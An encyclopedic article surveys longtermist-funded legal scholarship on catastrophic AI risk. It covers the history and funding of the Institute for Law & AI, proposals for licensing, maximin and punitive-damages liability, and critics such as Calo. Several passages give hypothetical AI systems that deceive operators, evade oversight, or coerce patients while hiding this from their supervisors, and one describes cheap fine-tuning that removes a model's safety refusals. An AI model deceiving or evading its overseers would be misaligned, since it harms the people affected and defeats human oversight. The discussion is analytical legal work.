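# Legal academics' critiques of longtermist-funded AI legal scholarship

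## The funded legal research and its critics

Since at least 2017, donors who prioritize humanity's long-term future have funded legal research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The research covers what courts, legislatures and regulators could do to prevent AI from causing very large-scale harm. The best-documented institution doing this work is the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with hubs in Washington and in Cambridge, England, which began at Harvard Law School as the Legal Priorities Project. A number of other legal academics think this work, or the wider concern behind it, is a mistake. Some say it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Others say that it suits the AI industry, that it rests on speculation, or that its researchers are accountable mainly to their funders.

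### Longtermism and the two kinds of risk

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that it is the most important one. The usual argument starts from the claim that people's welfare matters no less because they will be born later. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and some choices today could affect whether those people exist and how well they live. Much of the money and energy behind longtermism comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their donations and careers.

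Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm to people alive now, whether or not humanity's survival is at stake. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within a few generations. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today would compare that pandemic with extinction as one billion deaths against about eight billion, while a strong longtermist would see a vastly larger difference because extinction also removes everyone who would have lived afterwards.

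The choice between these views affects how governments weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. Cost-benefit analysis normally discounts future harms. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a harm a century away counts for about a twentieth as much as the same harm today, and a harm five centuries away counts for less than a millionth as much. In its 2022 annual report, the Legal Priorities Project used a longtermist version of the analysis instead of the traditional discount rates. It also tentatively proposed a "Most Important Case Hypothesis", that a law's net effect on society may depend mostly on how well it handles a few extreme cases, and much less on how it performs on average. Under that hypothesis, a liability rule that works in ten thousand ordinary disputes but fails in the one involving an engineered pandemic is a bad rule.

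People can want law that prevents catastrophes without accepting this view. The same annual report cited an argument by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman that advocates of such measures should appeal to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, including discounting. People who reject longtermism can therefore contribute to AI safety law (legal scholarship on preventing large-scale harm from advanced AI), as can people who have never taken money from a longtermist donor.

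### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

Accounts of when the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) began differ slightly. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, traces the idea to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School and says the organisation followed two years later, in 2020. LawAI's own account, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, puts the launch in 2019 and credits Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez, with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. The most likely explanation is that the founders started work informally in late 2019 and went public the next year. The EA Forum dates the post introducing the project to 30 August 2020 and the post presenting its research agenda to 6 January 2021.

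The early programme covered much more than AI. In 2022 the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers studied questions such as whether international law obliges states to reduce existential risk, which lawsuits might lower the risk of engineered pandemics, and whether people in different cultures support legal protection for future generations. The Legal Priorities Project also ran a writing competition on cost-benefit analysis, with prizes of up to $30,000, and held a conference on longtermism and the law with the University of Hamburg. Its week-long summer institute accepted 35 of 473 applicants; 85 percent of those who applied had little or no previous exposure to longtermism. John Bliss, a law professor who was studying these lawyers as a social movement, spent a year in residence.

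The plan then changed for two reasons. Because of ChatGPT and its successors, the staff now thought transformative AI might arrive much sooner than they had assumed. And in November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with the FTX Future Fund, which had just become the project's largest known donor. The staff reported that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to work that was openly about longtermism since the FTX crisis. For 2023 they planned less research on future generations in general and more on AI. They also planned more work on American law, because an American laboratory was most likely to build the systems that worried them, and more short reports that officials could use quickly. By February 2024 the organisation was recruiting under the name LawAI.

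The mission statement changed as well. In the 2022 report, it included mitigating existential risk and helping future generations to flourish. Today LawAI promises to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law", with no mention of the far future. The new wording may partly be a rebranding after FTX, which would fit the wariness that the staff described, but the subject of the work changed too. The plan for 2023 called for *more* work on existential risk, centred on AI, and less on the general rights of people not yet born.

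Most of LawAI's work in 2026 would look familiar to any technology-policy lawyer. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes three teams. The American team studies what powers regulators already have, how liability and insurance law will treat AI, and how rules could use "compute", the amount of specialised computing power used to develop a model, as a trigger for legal duties. In 2025 it briefed congressional staff on a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws and argued that the moratorium raised problems under the Senate's Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budgetary matter out of budget bills. It also commented on the executive order on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. This work doesn't depend on a view about the distant future.

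The European team is working with the University of Cambridge on a commentary on the parts of the EU AI Act that govern general-purpose models. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code.

The third team, Legal Frontiers, is by its own account the speculative one. It looks for new legal ideas to fit the AI systems it expects. Its main proposal so far is "law-following AI", the idea that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when a user orders them. It has since extended the idea to treaties and begun work on how governments and companies could automate compliance. All three teams share a theme for 2026, "radical optionality", which means choosing policies that keep later choices open while nobody knows how fast AI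 will advance.

LawAI also trains people through research fellowships, which drew 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 the year before. Two of its former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and other alumni work at AI companies, universities and think tanks. The institute's staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025, and it expects that number to grow by 50% in 2026.

### Who has paid

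Research counts as longtermist-funded when donors who prioritise the long-term future or existential risk pay for it. Four such donors appear in the early record. The Future Fund described its purpose as improving humanity's long-term prospects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports organisations that work on the long-term survival of civilisation. EA Funds pools donations from the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

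| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | May 2017 | Fellowship, research and meetings on AI governance |
| FTX Future Fund | Legal Priorities Project | Nearly $1.2 million | By July 2022 | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Legal Priorities Project | Over $260,000 | By July 2022 | – |
| EA Funds | Legal Priorities Project | Over $130,000 | By July 2022 | – |
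| Open Philanthropy | Legal Priorities Project | $34,000 | Probably 2023 | Research on litigation in South Asia |
| Open Philanthropy | Legal Priorities Project | $170,000 | June 2023 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | Legal Priorities Project | $75,000 | August 2023 | Summer fellowship in law and AI |

The oldest and largest of these grants went to an established law school, UCLA's, three years before the Legal Priorities Project introduced itself to the public. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law* lists Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, as the grant's investigator. The grant was to fund two fellows for three years under the professors Edward Parson and Richard Re, according to *UCLA School of Law* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It was more than the Legal Priorities Project took in during its first two years of filings.

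The three sums that the EA Forum gives for July 2022 total nearly $1.6 million. The organisation's tax filings, which ProPublica reproduces under the legal name *Legal Priorities Inc*, show total income of about $2.4 million for 2020 to 2022. Three longtermist donors therefore supplied about two-thirds of the early money, assuming that the Future Fund paid what it had promised before it collapsed. The project wrote that it had relied primarily on large grantmakers in the effective altruism community and wanted to diversify. It had by then applied for 14 grants, of which funders had paid ten in full and three in part, with one still undecided.

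Open Philanthropy reports the amounts and purposes of the three later grants. The dates for the two larger ones come from Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project*, a secondary compilation. The three grants total $279,000, which mattered a good deal at the time because in 2023 the organisation spent about $153,000 more than it received. It ended that year with net assets of $225,945, enough to cover roughly ten weeks of spending.

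By 2024 it was rich for a legal think tank. It took in $7,852,814 that year, about eight times its 2023 income, and spent $2,055,293, according to the latest filing on ProPublica. Gifts and grants made up 98 percent of the income.

Most of that money came from donors who have not been publicly identified. The *Legal Priorities Inc* page on Grantable, a commercial database that draws on grantmakers' tax filings, attributes $4,974,689 in 2024 to the National Philanthropic Trust. The trust holds accounts for donors and distributes their gifts at their request, so the person or foundation behind a gift does not appear in its filing. Grantable also lists a $34,000 payment through the trust in 2023, the exact sum that Open Philanthropy recommended for the South Asian litigation research. Open Philanthropy therefore probably used the trust for that grant, but many other donors use it too, so the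 match is weak evidence about the source of the 2024 money.

The database is also incomplete. It omits the $170,000 grant, and the gifts it lists for 2024 fall about $2.4 million short of that year's contributions, though grantmakers and recipients may use different fiscal years. Two of the smaller entries do come from funders with a known interest in existential risk: $75,000 from Good Ventures, evidently the fellowship grant, and $15,000 from the Future of Life Institute for research on global governance.

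In 2025 LawAI spent $5.1 million, about 71 percent of it on staff. In its annual report, it thanks foundations and individual donors without naming any, and says it means to stay independent of commercial and political influence. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, recommends LawAI to them. In *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, it says that AI's risks could alter the trajectory of human civilisation and that LawAI could use considerably more money. The first is a longtermist sort of reason, which hints at the kind of donor LawAI now attracts. LawAI's longtermist funding is documented up to 2023, but for most of its present budget it is an inference.

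Besides LawAI, Open Philanthropy has backed the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which works to expand academic study of AI law and policy. Good Ventures lists a grant of $846,265 to the institute.

### The professors and CLAIR

University professors write a good part of the research that appears under LawAI's name. Early in 2026 LawAI published *Superintelligence and Law* by Noam Kolt, and *How to Count AIs*, on liability for AI agents, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib. None of these four is on LawAI's permanent staff, which includes O'Keefe, its director of research, and Mackenzie Arnold, who runs its American team. LawAI lists Salib and Alan Rozenshtein as visiting senior fellows, Gabriel Weil as a non-resident senior fellow, and Arbel, Kolt, Bliss and several others as research affiliates. Winter is both LawAI's director and an assistant professor at Cambridge. These job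 titles don't show which of the outside scholars receive money, or for which papers.

Arbel is also a co-director of the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), a separate body with its own research agenda. The profile *Yonathan Arbel* from Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre at the University of Colorado, lists this role and gives his main post as professor of law at the University of Alabama. None of the grants described above went to CLAIR, so they do not show that CLAIR and LawAI are one operation with the same backers, despite their overlap. Calling CLAIR or an article by one of its professors longtermist-funded would require evidence of a particular grant, not just an affiliation with LawAI.

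### The critics

The critics come from parts of legal academia that have little else in common. Technology-law scholars study how law should treat robots, personal data and automated decisions. Scholars of law and political economy study how legal rules create and protect economic power. Free-market sceptics doubt that regulators know enough about a new technology to restrict it sensibly.

Ryan Calo belongs to the first group. His *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) is a general guide to the field, with a short passage critical of the idea of an AI apocalypse. Margot Kaminski, also a technology-law scholar, wrote *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) about risk regulation, which manages the chance of future harm, for example through impact assessments, instead of compensating harm already done. Julie Cohen's *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) is about the very rich men who control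 the largest technology companies. John McGinnis, in *Accelerating AI* (2010), opposed bans and broad regulation of AI but wanted the government to support research into making it safe.

| Name | Post | Field | Actual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Calo | University of Washington School of Law | Technology law | Heavy attention to AI as an existential threat |
| Margot Kaminski | University of Colorado Law School | Technology law | Risk regulation as a style of governing AI |
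| Julie Cohen | Georgetown University Law Center | Law and political economy | The power of technology's richest owners |
| John McGinnis | Northwestern University School of Law | Constitutional law, free-market | Bans and broad restrictions on AI development |

None of these four works is about longtermist-funded legal scholarship. Calo and McGinnis wrote before the Legal Priorities Project existed. Kaminski's concern extends to laws unrelated to human extinction, and Cohen's is with a class of owners, not a school of legal writing. Each may still have an argument that applies to a LawAI paper, but that has to be shown. Calo's complaint about the AI apocalypse, for example, is relevant to an article that relies on the risk of extinction, but much less relevant to a memo about the Byrd Rule, even if the same donor paid for both.

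## The case for legal work on catastrophic AI risk

The argument that lawyers neglect unlikely disasters predates all these grants. Richard Posner made it in *Catastrophe* (2004), when he was a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in law and economics, which assesses legal rules by their costs and benefits. The book covers events with a small but plausible chance of killing everyone. Its examples include asteroids, particle accelerators, abrupt global warming and bioterrorism (Center for Effective Government, *Cost-benefit has its limits*, 2005), as well as artificial intelligence.

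Posner complained that his own profession, law, was "making little contribution to the control of catastrophic risks", according to the abstract of his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*. He thought the social sciences were doing no better, apart from economics, which had a large literature on global warming. As part of the remedy, he wanted education to make more lawyers and judges comfortable with hard scientific questions, though he didn't expect them to know the answers. He also proposed a "Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response", according to the Complete Review, a book-review site that found several of his ideas sensible and others contentious.

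A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of spending on prevention. But nobody can say whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the book's subject as events with extreme consequences and indeterminate probabilities. Posner still remained committed to cost-benefit analysis in principle.

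Posner suggested that lawyers might be making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much vigorous responses to terrorism would restrict civil liberties. His claim shows a danger in this way of thinking, because almost any loss of liberty can seem justified when the harm to avoid is everyone's death. Legal scholars who now write about AI partly guard against this by counting mass surveillance and totalitarian government among the catastrophes they want to prevent.

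### An agenda for lawyers

Twenty years after Posner's book, a group of law professors tried to organise the kind of research he had found missing. In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met in San Francisco at the Center for AI Safety, which hosts a public statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of AI scientists. The following March, eight legal scholars published a research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They define their concern as large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom" and make no appeal to future generations. They expect the harm to come from AI-assisted bioterrorism, cyberattacks, warfare, manipulation, mass surveillance or totalitarianism.

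They think lawyers can help mainly because the central technical problem looks familiar. This is the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Kolt, one of the eight, gives an example in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). An AI system with the goal of saving energy at water-treatment plants might cut off their power, because nobody specified that the plants had to keep running. Even if the developers corrected the goal, the system might learn to shut plants down only when the operators wouldn't notice.

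To a lawyer, these are principal-agent problems. A principal, such as an employer or a company's shareholders, relies on an agent who has different interests and can't be watched all the time. Corporate, employment and contract law offer many partial solutions, including duties of loyalty, audits, performance pay and damages for breach. Lawyers also know that no contract covers every eventuality, which is why the agenda includes the question of what research on incomplete contracts could teach engineers who specify a goal badly.

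The analogy has limits. Most legal remedies work on an agent who fears losing money, a job or liberty, and an AI system may fear none of these. A court can also assume that a human manager knows he mustn't cut off a town's water to reduce the electricity bill, even if his contract doesn't say so. The law's existing remedies will therefore apply more easily to the companies that build AI than to the systems themselves. The eight scholars seem aware of this, since they ask whether safety rules should apply to the engineer, the company or the system, and how anyone could audit a system that may be inscrutable and possibly deceitful.

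They also argue more broadly that lawyers think about private incentives, design rules for complex systems whose behaviour is hard to anticipate, and translate between disciplines. Economists could claim much the same about themselves. The agenda's 64 questions are better evidence, because many of them need a lawyer. For example, if the government shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, would that be a "taking" for which it owed the owner compensation? Would AI companies break antitrust law if they agreed to pause development? How far does the First Amendment limit regulation of a model's unsafe outputs?

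The agenda includes several questions about the industry's influence over its own rules: how to avoid regulatory capture (when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control), how far to trust self-regulation, and whether safety rules would raise barriers to entry and hamper competition. The scholars don't answer any of these questions, but they were aware of the problem from the beginning.

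### Regulating the technology as a whole

Two of the eight, Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, defended the position more fully in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, written with Albert Lin of the University of California, Davis. The article opens with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which participants asked a language model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. Meta had trained the model to refuse such requests, at an estimated cost of $5 million, and it did refuse. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. The experiment shows how cheaply somebody with a copy of a model can undo its developer's precautions. It doesn't show that the model made an attack feasible, because, as Arbel, Tokson and Lin concede, the recipe isn't the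 hardest part of making a biological weapon.

Most of the risks the article then lists are less exotic. It starts with harms AI already causes. Amazon's hiring algorithm downgraded women because men had been hired more often in the past. Fraudsters could rent a model called WormGPT for $100 a month to write scam emails. The retailer Target used an algorithm to predict which customers were pregnant, and its coupons for baby clothes revealed a teenager's pregnancy to her father before she had told him. The future risks include mass unemployment, autonomous weapons, new forms of dictatorship and terrorism, and fake recordings that destroy trust in elections. Misaligned AI and human extinction come last. The article describes a large-scale calamity as unlikely and an existential one as even less likely, but serious enough to act on.

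From this they argue for systemic regulation, which means regulating AI as a technology, from design to deployment, instead of only its separate uses. The alternative is one law for AI in hiring, another for AI in lending, and so on. An IBM executive recommended that approach to Congress in 2023. Arbel and colleagues think it would fail for four reasons:

- Some risks come from the technology itself. A model that can infer people's health or religion from their purchases threatens privacy wherever somebody runs it.
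- AI has too many uses for legislatures to write a good law about each one.
- Developers can't control what other people do with a general-purpose model after its release. Users downloaded BERT, a popular language model, 38 million times in February 2024 alone, and people can run large models on a home computer without leaving any trace for a regulator to find.
- New abilities appear unpredictably, so any list of regulated uses soon goes out of date.

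The point about release is the hardest to answer. A law against designing pathogens with AI does little to stop someone running a model in secret, but a check on the model before its release might have stopped them. The claim that harms are inherent in the technology is weaker. The authors say that sorting people by historical data inherently leads to discrimination, but a hiring algorithm discriminates against applicants only when an employer uses it, and employment law can reach the employer.

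Their main proposal is to require approval in advance. A company might need a licence before developing a new AI system or applying one in a new context, and regulators would examine the system's objectives, training and testing as well as its deployment. An accident at OpenAI illustrates why training matters. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so a model learned to produce the text that human raters had scored lowest. The researchers were asleep, and nobody noticed until training had finished. A law about how customers use AI products would not have covered this accident.

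The paper also proposes public funding for alignment research, and possibly a legal duty on AI companies to pay for some of it. It recommends restricting or banning the most dangerous practices, such as building AI that improves itself recursively, and caution in the open release of models. State laws and private lawsuits would play a part too. Internationally, it suggests public registries of AI systems alongside treaties and softer agreements. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry, started without a worldwide agreement and now holds about 454,000 studies from more than 200 countries.

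Requiring a licence for every new system and every new context would be an enormous task. The article sets out general principles, so it doesn't specify how large the licensing agency would be or which models the agency could safely ignore. A reader could accept all its claims about pandemics and still want to require licences only for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

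### Preparing for algorithmic black swans

Kolt's article is about disasters that regulators can't list in advance. A black swan, as the writer Nassim Taleb uses the term, is an event with extreme effects that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's examples are the 2008 recession, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, all of which humanity survived. He argues that unsafe AI could cause events on a similar scale, which he calls algorithmic black swans.

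Kolt says companies won't prevent such harms unprompted because other people suffer most of them. In his example, a programmer uses an AI assistant to write software, and the finished program contains a security flaw. The victims are the program's users, who never chose the assistant, may be unable to trace the flaw to it, and may each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. Competition makes things worse, since a developer that stops to fix such problems can lose its lead to one that doesn't.

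He saw three gaps in the American and European proposals for regulating AI at the time. The first was general-purpose systems, whose defects spread to every product built on them. The main American proposals didn't mention such systems, and the draft EU AI Act let a provider escape the stricter rules by telling customers, in the instructions, not to use the system for anything high-risk. The second gap was misuse. Researchers had adapted a drug-discovery model to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours, yet the draft Act exempted systems developed for scientific research. The third was gradual damage to political institutions. A recommendation algorithm can get more clicks by making its users' views more extreme, because people with extreme views are more predictable, and a law that applies only when a consumer is injured may not cover this harm.

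The EU has since extended the AI Act to general-purpose models, which narrowed the first gap. Some of Kolt's criticisms of the draft are therefore out of date, but the change also suggests that lawmakers came to share his concern.

The first of Kolt's five principles is to anticipate large-scale harm. David Collingridge described the difficulty with this long before modern AI. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody can foresee its social consequences, and by the time they are obvious, changing it has become difficult and expensive. Kolt's answer is for regulators to get better information by testing the most advanced systems, requiring companies to disclose their own tests and protecting whistleblowers.

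The second principle is to use several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. For instance, cloud companies might vet their customers while governments subsidise safety research and developers limit access to their most powerful models. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand if they are independent, but could do so one time in ten if they share a weakness.

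The third principle is that regulation should keep working as AI spreads. Kolt would do this by automating more of the auditing instead of hiring many more officials. The fourth is to experiment. A government could pay people who find flaws in high-risk systems, offer different rewards to randomly chosen groups, and plant some flaws to see whether anybody finds them. This is the most practical idea in the article, and it would work just as well for finding discrimination as for finding flaws that could lead to catastrophe.

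Kolt reports no grant from a longtermist donor in his author note, and neither do Arbel and his co-authors in theirs. Kolt's note lists a Vanier Canada scholarship and an affiliation with LawAI.

### Choosing by the worst case

Kolt's fifth principle is that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to the worst outcomes. Both articles face the difficulty Posner faced, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities and nobody has reliable ones for an AI catastrophe. Both recommend maximin, the rule that regulators should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

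Suppose a government can leave AI unregulated or require approval for new models. Without regulation, the country might gain $10 trillion or suffer a disaster that kills millions. With regulation, it might gain $6 trillion or, at worst, nothing. Maximin favours regulation because its worst outcome is better, so nobody has to estimate the chance of the disaster. The rule's weakness is that it would favour regulation even if that chance were one in a trillion.

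The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom both articles rely, considers maximin a poor guide to most public policy. According to Kolt, Sunstein would reserve it for risks that can't be assigned probabilities. Kolt thinks AI poses such risks. He understands the precautionary principle as putting safety above everything else, and he prefers maximin because the principle gives too little weight to what society loses by not using a technology. Heavy restrictions could even hold back tools that would make AI safer.

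Arbel and colleagues treat maximin as one kind of precaution, and quote Posner's view that uncertain catastrophes call for giving "serious consideration to increasing our efforts at prevention". To the objection that caution would do more harm than good, they reply that many of AI's benefits bring harms, as when economic growth comes from replacing workers, and that regulation can reduce these harms without banning the technology. They argue that preventing extinction can be worth a massive sacrifice, because human life is already valuable and people will go on inventing things without superhuman AI. If an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic made more powerful AI necessary, they add, governments could relax the rules. They also believe there is an ethical duty to err on the side of caution, particularly since later generations can decide to go faster.

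The reply about the asteroid is the least convincing of these. A government could suspend its licensing rules in a day, but building the AI system it needed might take years. The paper raises this problem in a footnote and responds that the problem can't justify having no regulation at all. That is true, but it doesn't help a regulator decide how much delay is too much.

### Charging developers for near misses

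Gabriel Weil would rely much less on officials. Tort law lets people sue over careless driving, defective products and most other private wrongs except broken contracts. In theory, a company that has to pay for the harm it causes will take as much care as the harm warrants, and the government doesn't need to know which precautions work. Weil sees this as the great advantage of liability, because even the leading developers don't yet know how to make their systems safe. He told Daniel Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that a company should want to wait six months for better safety tools if it thought releasing a system now carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction.

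American law doesn't give companies that incentive yet. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two defects: victims must prove negligence, and punitive damages are hard to get. He would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. The law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

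Nobody can sue after human extinction. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil points out that lesser disasters would also leave victims without full compensation, because the award would bankrupt the company or the legal system would have stopped working. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would come to about $10 trillion. Weil believed in 2024 that insurance policies covered at most about $10 billion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters of this size. If so, ordinary compensation leaves most of the risk out of a developer's calculations.

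He would make developers pay for the uninsurable risk when their systems cause a smaller harm. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them instead of telling its supervisors, and some become ill and sue. The court would compensate them as usual. It would then ask how much worse the outcome might have been, given what the developer knew or should have known when it released the system, and add punitive damages for that risk.

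Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the amount:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive damages. N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the larger danger, compared with the average injury.

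Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 million in compensable harm and a one-in-10-million chance of causing $100 trillion in harm that no court could make anyone pay for. The expected losses are $1 million and $10 million. Now suppose the smaller accident happens, one group of plaintiffs suffers all the harm, and their injury has an average connection to the larger danger, so the last fraction equals 1. Punitive damages are then $10 million × ($100 million ÷ $1 million), or $1 billion, which is ten times the compensation. Before the accident, the developer had a 1 percent chance of having to pay that $1 billion, so its expected punitive payment was $10 million, the same as the expected loss from the uninsurable harm.

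This works only if CT means the harm expected beforehand. Weil defines it that way, but later in the same post he treats it as the harm the system actually did. On that second reading, CT in the example is $100 million instead of $1 million, which reduces the punitive damages to $10 million and the developer's expected payment to $100,000. That is too little to change the developer's behaviour, so the first reading must be right.

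The formula also makes it hard for a developer to save money by preventing only the small accidents. If the company halves the chance of the $100 million accident and does nothing about the larger danger, the punitive award doubles to $2 billion and the expected payment stays at $10 million. The last fraction directs more of the money to injuries most closely tied to the uninsurable risk. Weil gives an injury a value of 1 if halving the expected harm from it would also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if doing so would reduce that risk by only 10 percent. A patient the system coerced might therefore receive five times as much as someone who suffered the same loss from a routine software fault.

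The size of the award depends on N, which a jury would have to estimate after hearing experts disagree. Weil suggests testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, then adding up the expected harm from each known route to disaster to get a minimum figure. He says juries needn't be accurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. Even that would be difficult for juries. In the example, if a jury accepted an expert's estimate that the chance of the larger disaster was one in a billion, the award would fall from $1 billion to $10 million.

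The proposal would also require a large change in the law. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's Due Process Clause limits how far they can exceed compensatory damages. Weil calls his recommendations controversial, although he says most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the politics. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, he concedes that liability can't make the first company in a race pay for the recklessness it provokes in its rivals, and that his punitive damages don't work for a disaster with no smaller accident before it.

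Other scholars of AI risk would give tort law a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil replied to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He doesn't oppose regulation, but he wants any new statute to state expressly that it doesn't displace tort claims.

By February 2026, when Weil was due to speak at Harvard, his plan included compulsory liability insurance. Harvard College (2026) describes a requirement that would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurance would help because a company with few assets could go bankrupt rather than pay a large judgment, and so has little reason to fear one.

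Other recent work, including LawAI's work on law-following AI and *How to Count AIs*, has turned from the companies to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The Lawfare agenda had already raised the question of whether some autonomous systems should be liable themselves, as corporations are. All this would matter to the victim of an AI agent's fraud, whether or not AI ever threatened humanity's survival.

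### How much of this needs longtermism

Very little of the case depends on longtermism. Longtermists may have funded some of the research, but people who care only about those now alive also have ample reason to want laws that prevent pandemics, attacks on power grids and AI-assisted dictatorship. Even the $100 trillion disaster used to illustrate Weil's formula is equivalent to about 10 million deaths at $10 million a life, far short of extinction.

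Reducing the risk of extinction can be justified without longtermism if the probability is high enough. In Filan's interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk comes to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million per life. The second comes to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion, without counting anybody who hasn't been born. A regulation that removed the second risk for less than $80 billion would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

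Longtermism makes a difference when the probability of extinction is tiny. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth about $80,000, less than the cost of a short official inquiry. Counting a million future people for every person alive raises that to $80 billion. Weil comes close to this reasoning when he says that the law should make developers feel the loss of "all future civilization" as well as eight billion deaths. If a jury took that literally, N, and therefore the award, could be almost any number.

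Arbel and colleagues go further than Weil. They call extinction "a harm far greater than the immense sum" of the deaths involved, because it would end human history and prevent all the good that people might someday do. This is partly a longtermist claim, but it also concerns people alive now, whose work gets some of its meaning from the expectation that others will build on it. A scientist halfway to curing a disease, for example, has her own reasons to care whether there will be patients in the next century.

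Longtermism matters most in deciding how long to wait for AI's benefits. The paper's argument that later generations can always speed up does little for people who are dying today. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could save one in a hundred of them, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Considering only people now alive, that delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction by at least one in 13,000. A longtermist would accept the same delay for a far smaller reduction.

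## The objection that existential risk draws attention from present harms

People who disagree about how long to wait for AI's benefits often also disagree about what lawyers, legislators and donors should work on now. Ryan Calo made the critics' case in a 2023 essay for the science magazine Undark, arguing that concern about human extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, by which he meant errors and invented facts, discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs, growing inequality and damage to the environment.

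Calo was responding to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". He criticized the statement and the industry figures who signed it, not legal scholarship or its donors. He came closest to those when he predicted that action on extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to computer science labs willing to "speak the language of longtermism". Anyone using his argument against LawAI therefore has to adapt it.

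### Calo's argument

Calo accepts that society could in theory deal with both kinds of problem, but says that in practice money and attention are finite. He then points to the word "priority", which means ranking one thing above another, so the signatories themselves seemed to acknowledge a trade-off. If people rank a speculative risk above harms that are already happening, the opportunity cost is whatever the same effort would have achieved against those harms.

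The point about the word "priority" is weak, because the statement puts extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war without mentioning discrimination or surveillance, and a government can have several priorities at once. But the argument doesn't depend on that point, since time spent on extinction can't be spent on other problems, whatever the signatories meant. Calo still has to show that this time would otherwise have gone to present harms.

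Calo had been making versions of this argument for years. In 2016 he and the AI researcher Kate Crawford wrote in Nature that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. A year later, Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) added the worry that these fears could also distract policymakers and draw investment away from research on AI's present social effects. He called opportunity cost the strongest argument against dwelling on a robot takeover, and cited the information scientist Solon Barocas's warning of an "AI Policy Winter". (An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI research dries up.) The rest of the essay shows what Calo thought lawyers should work on instead, such as whether constitutional privacy rights survive facial recognition in public places, or how a defendant can challenge a computer-generated risk score when the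 software is a trade secret.

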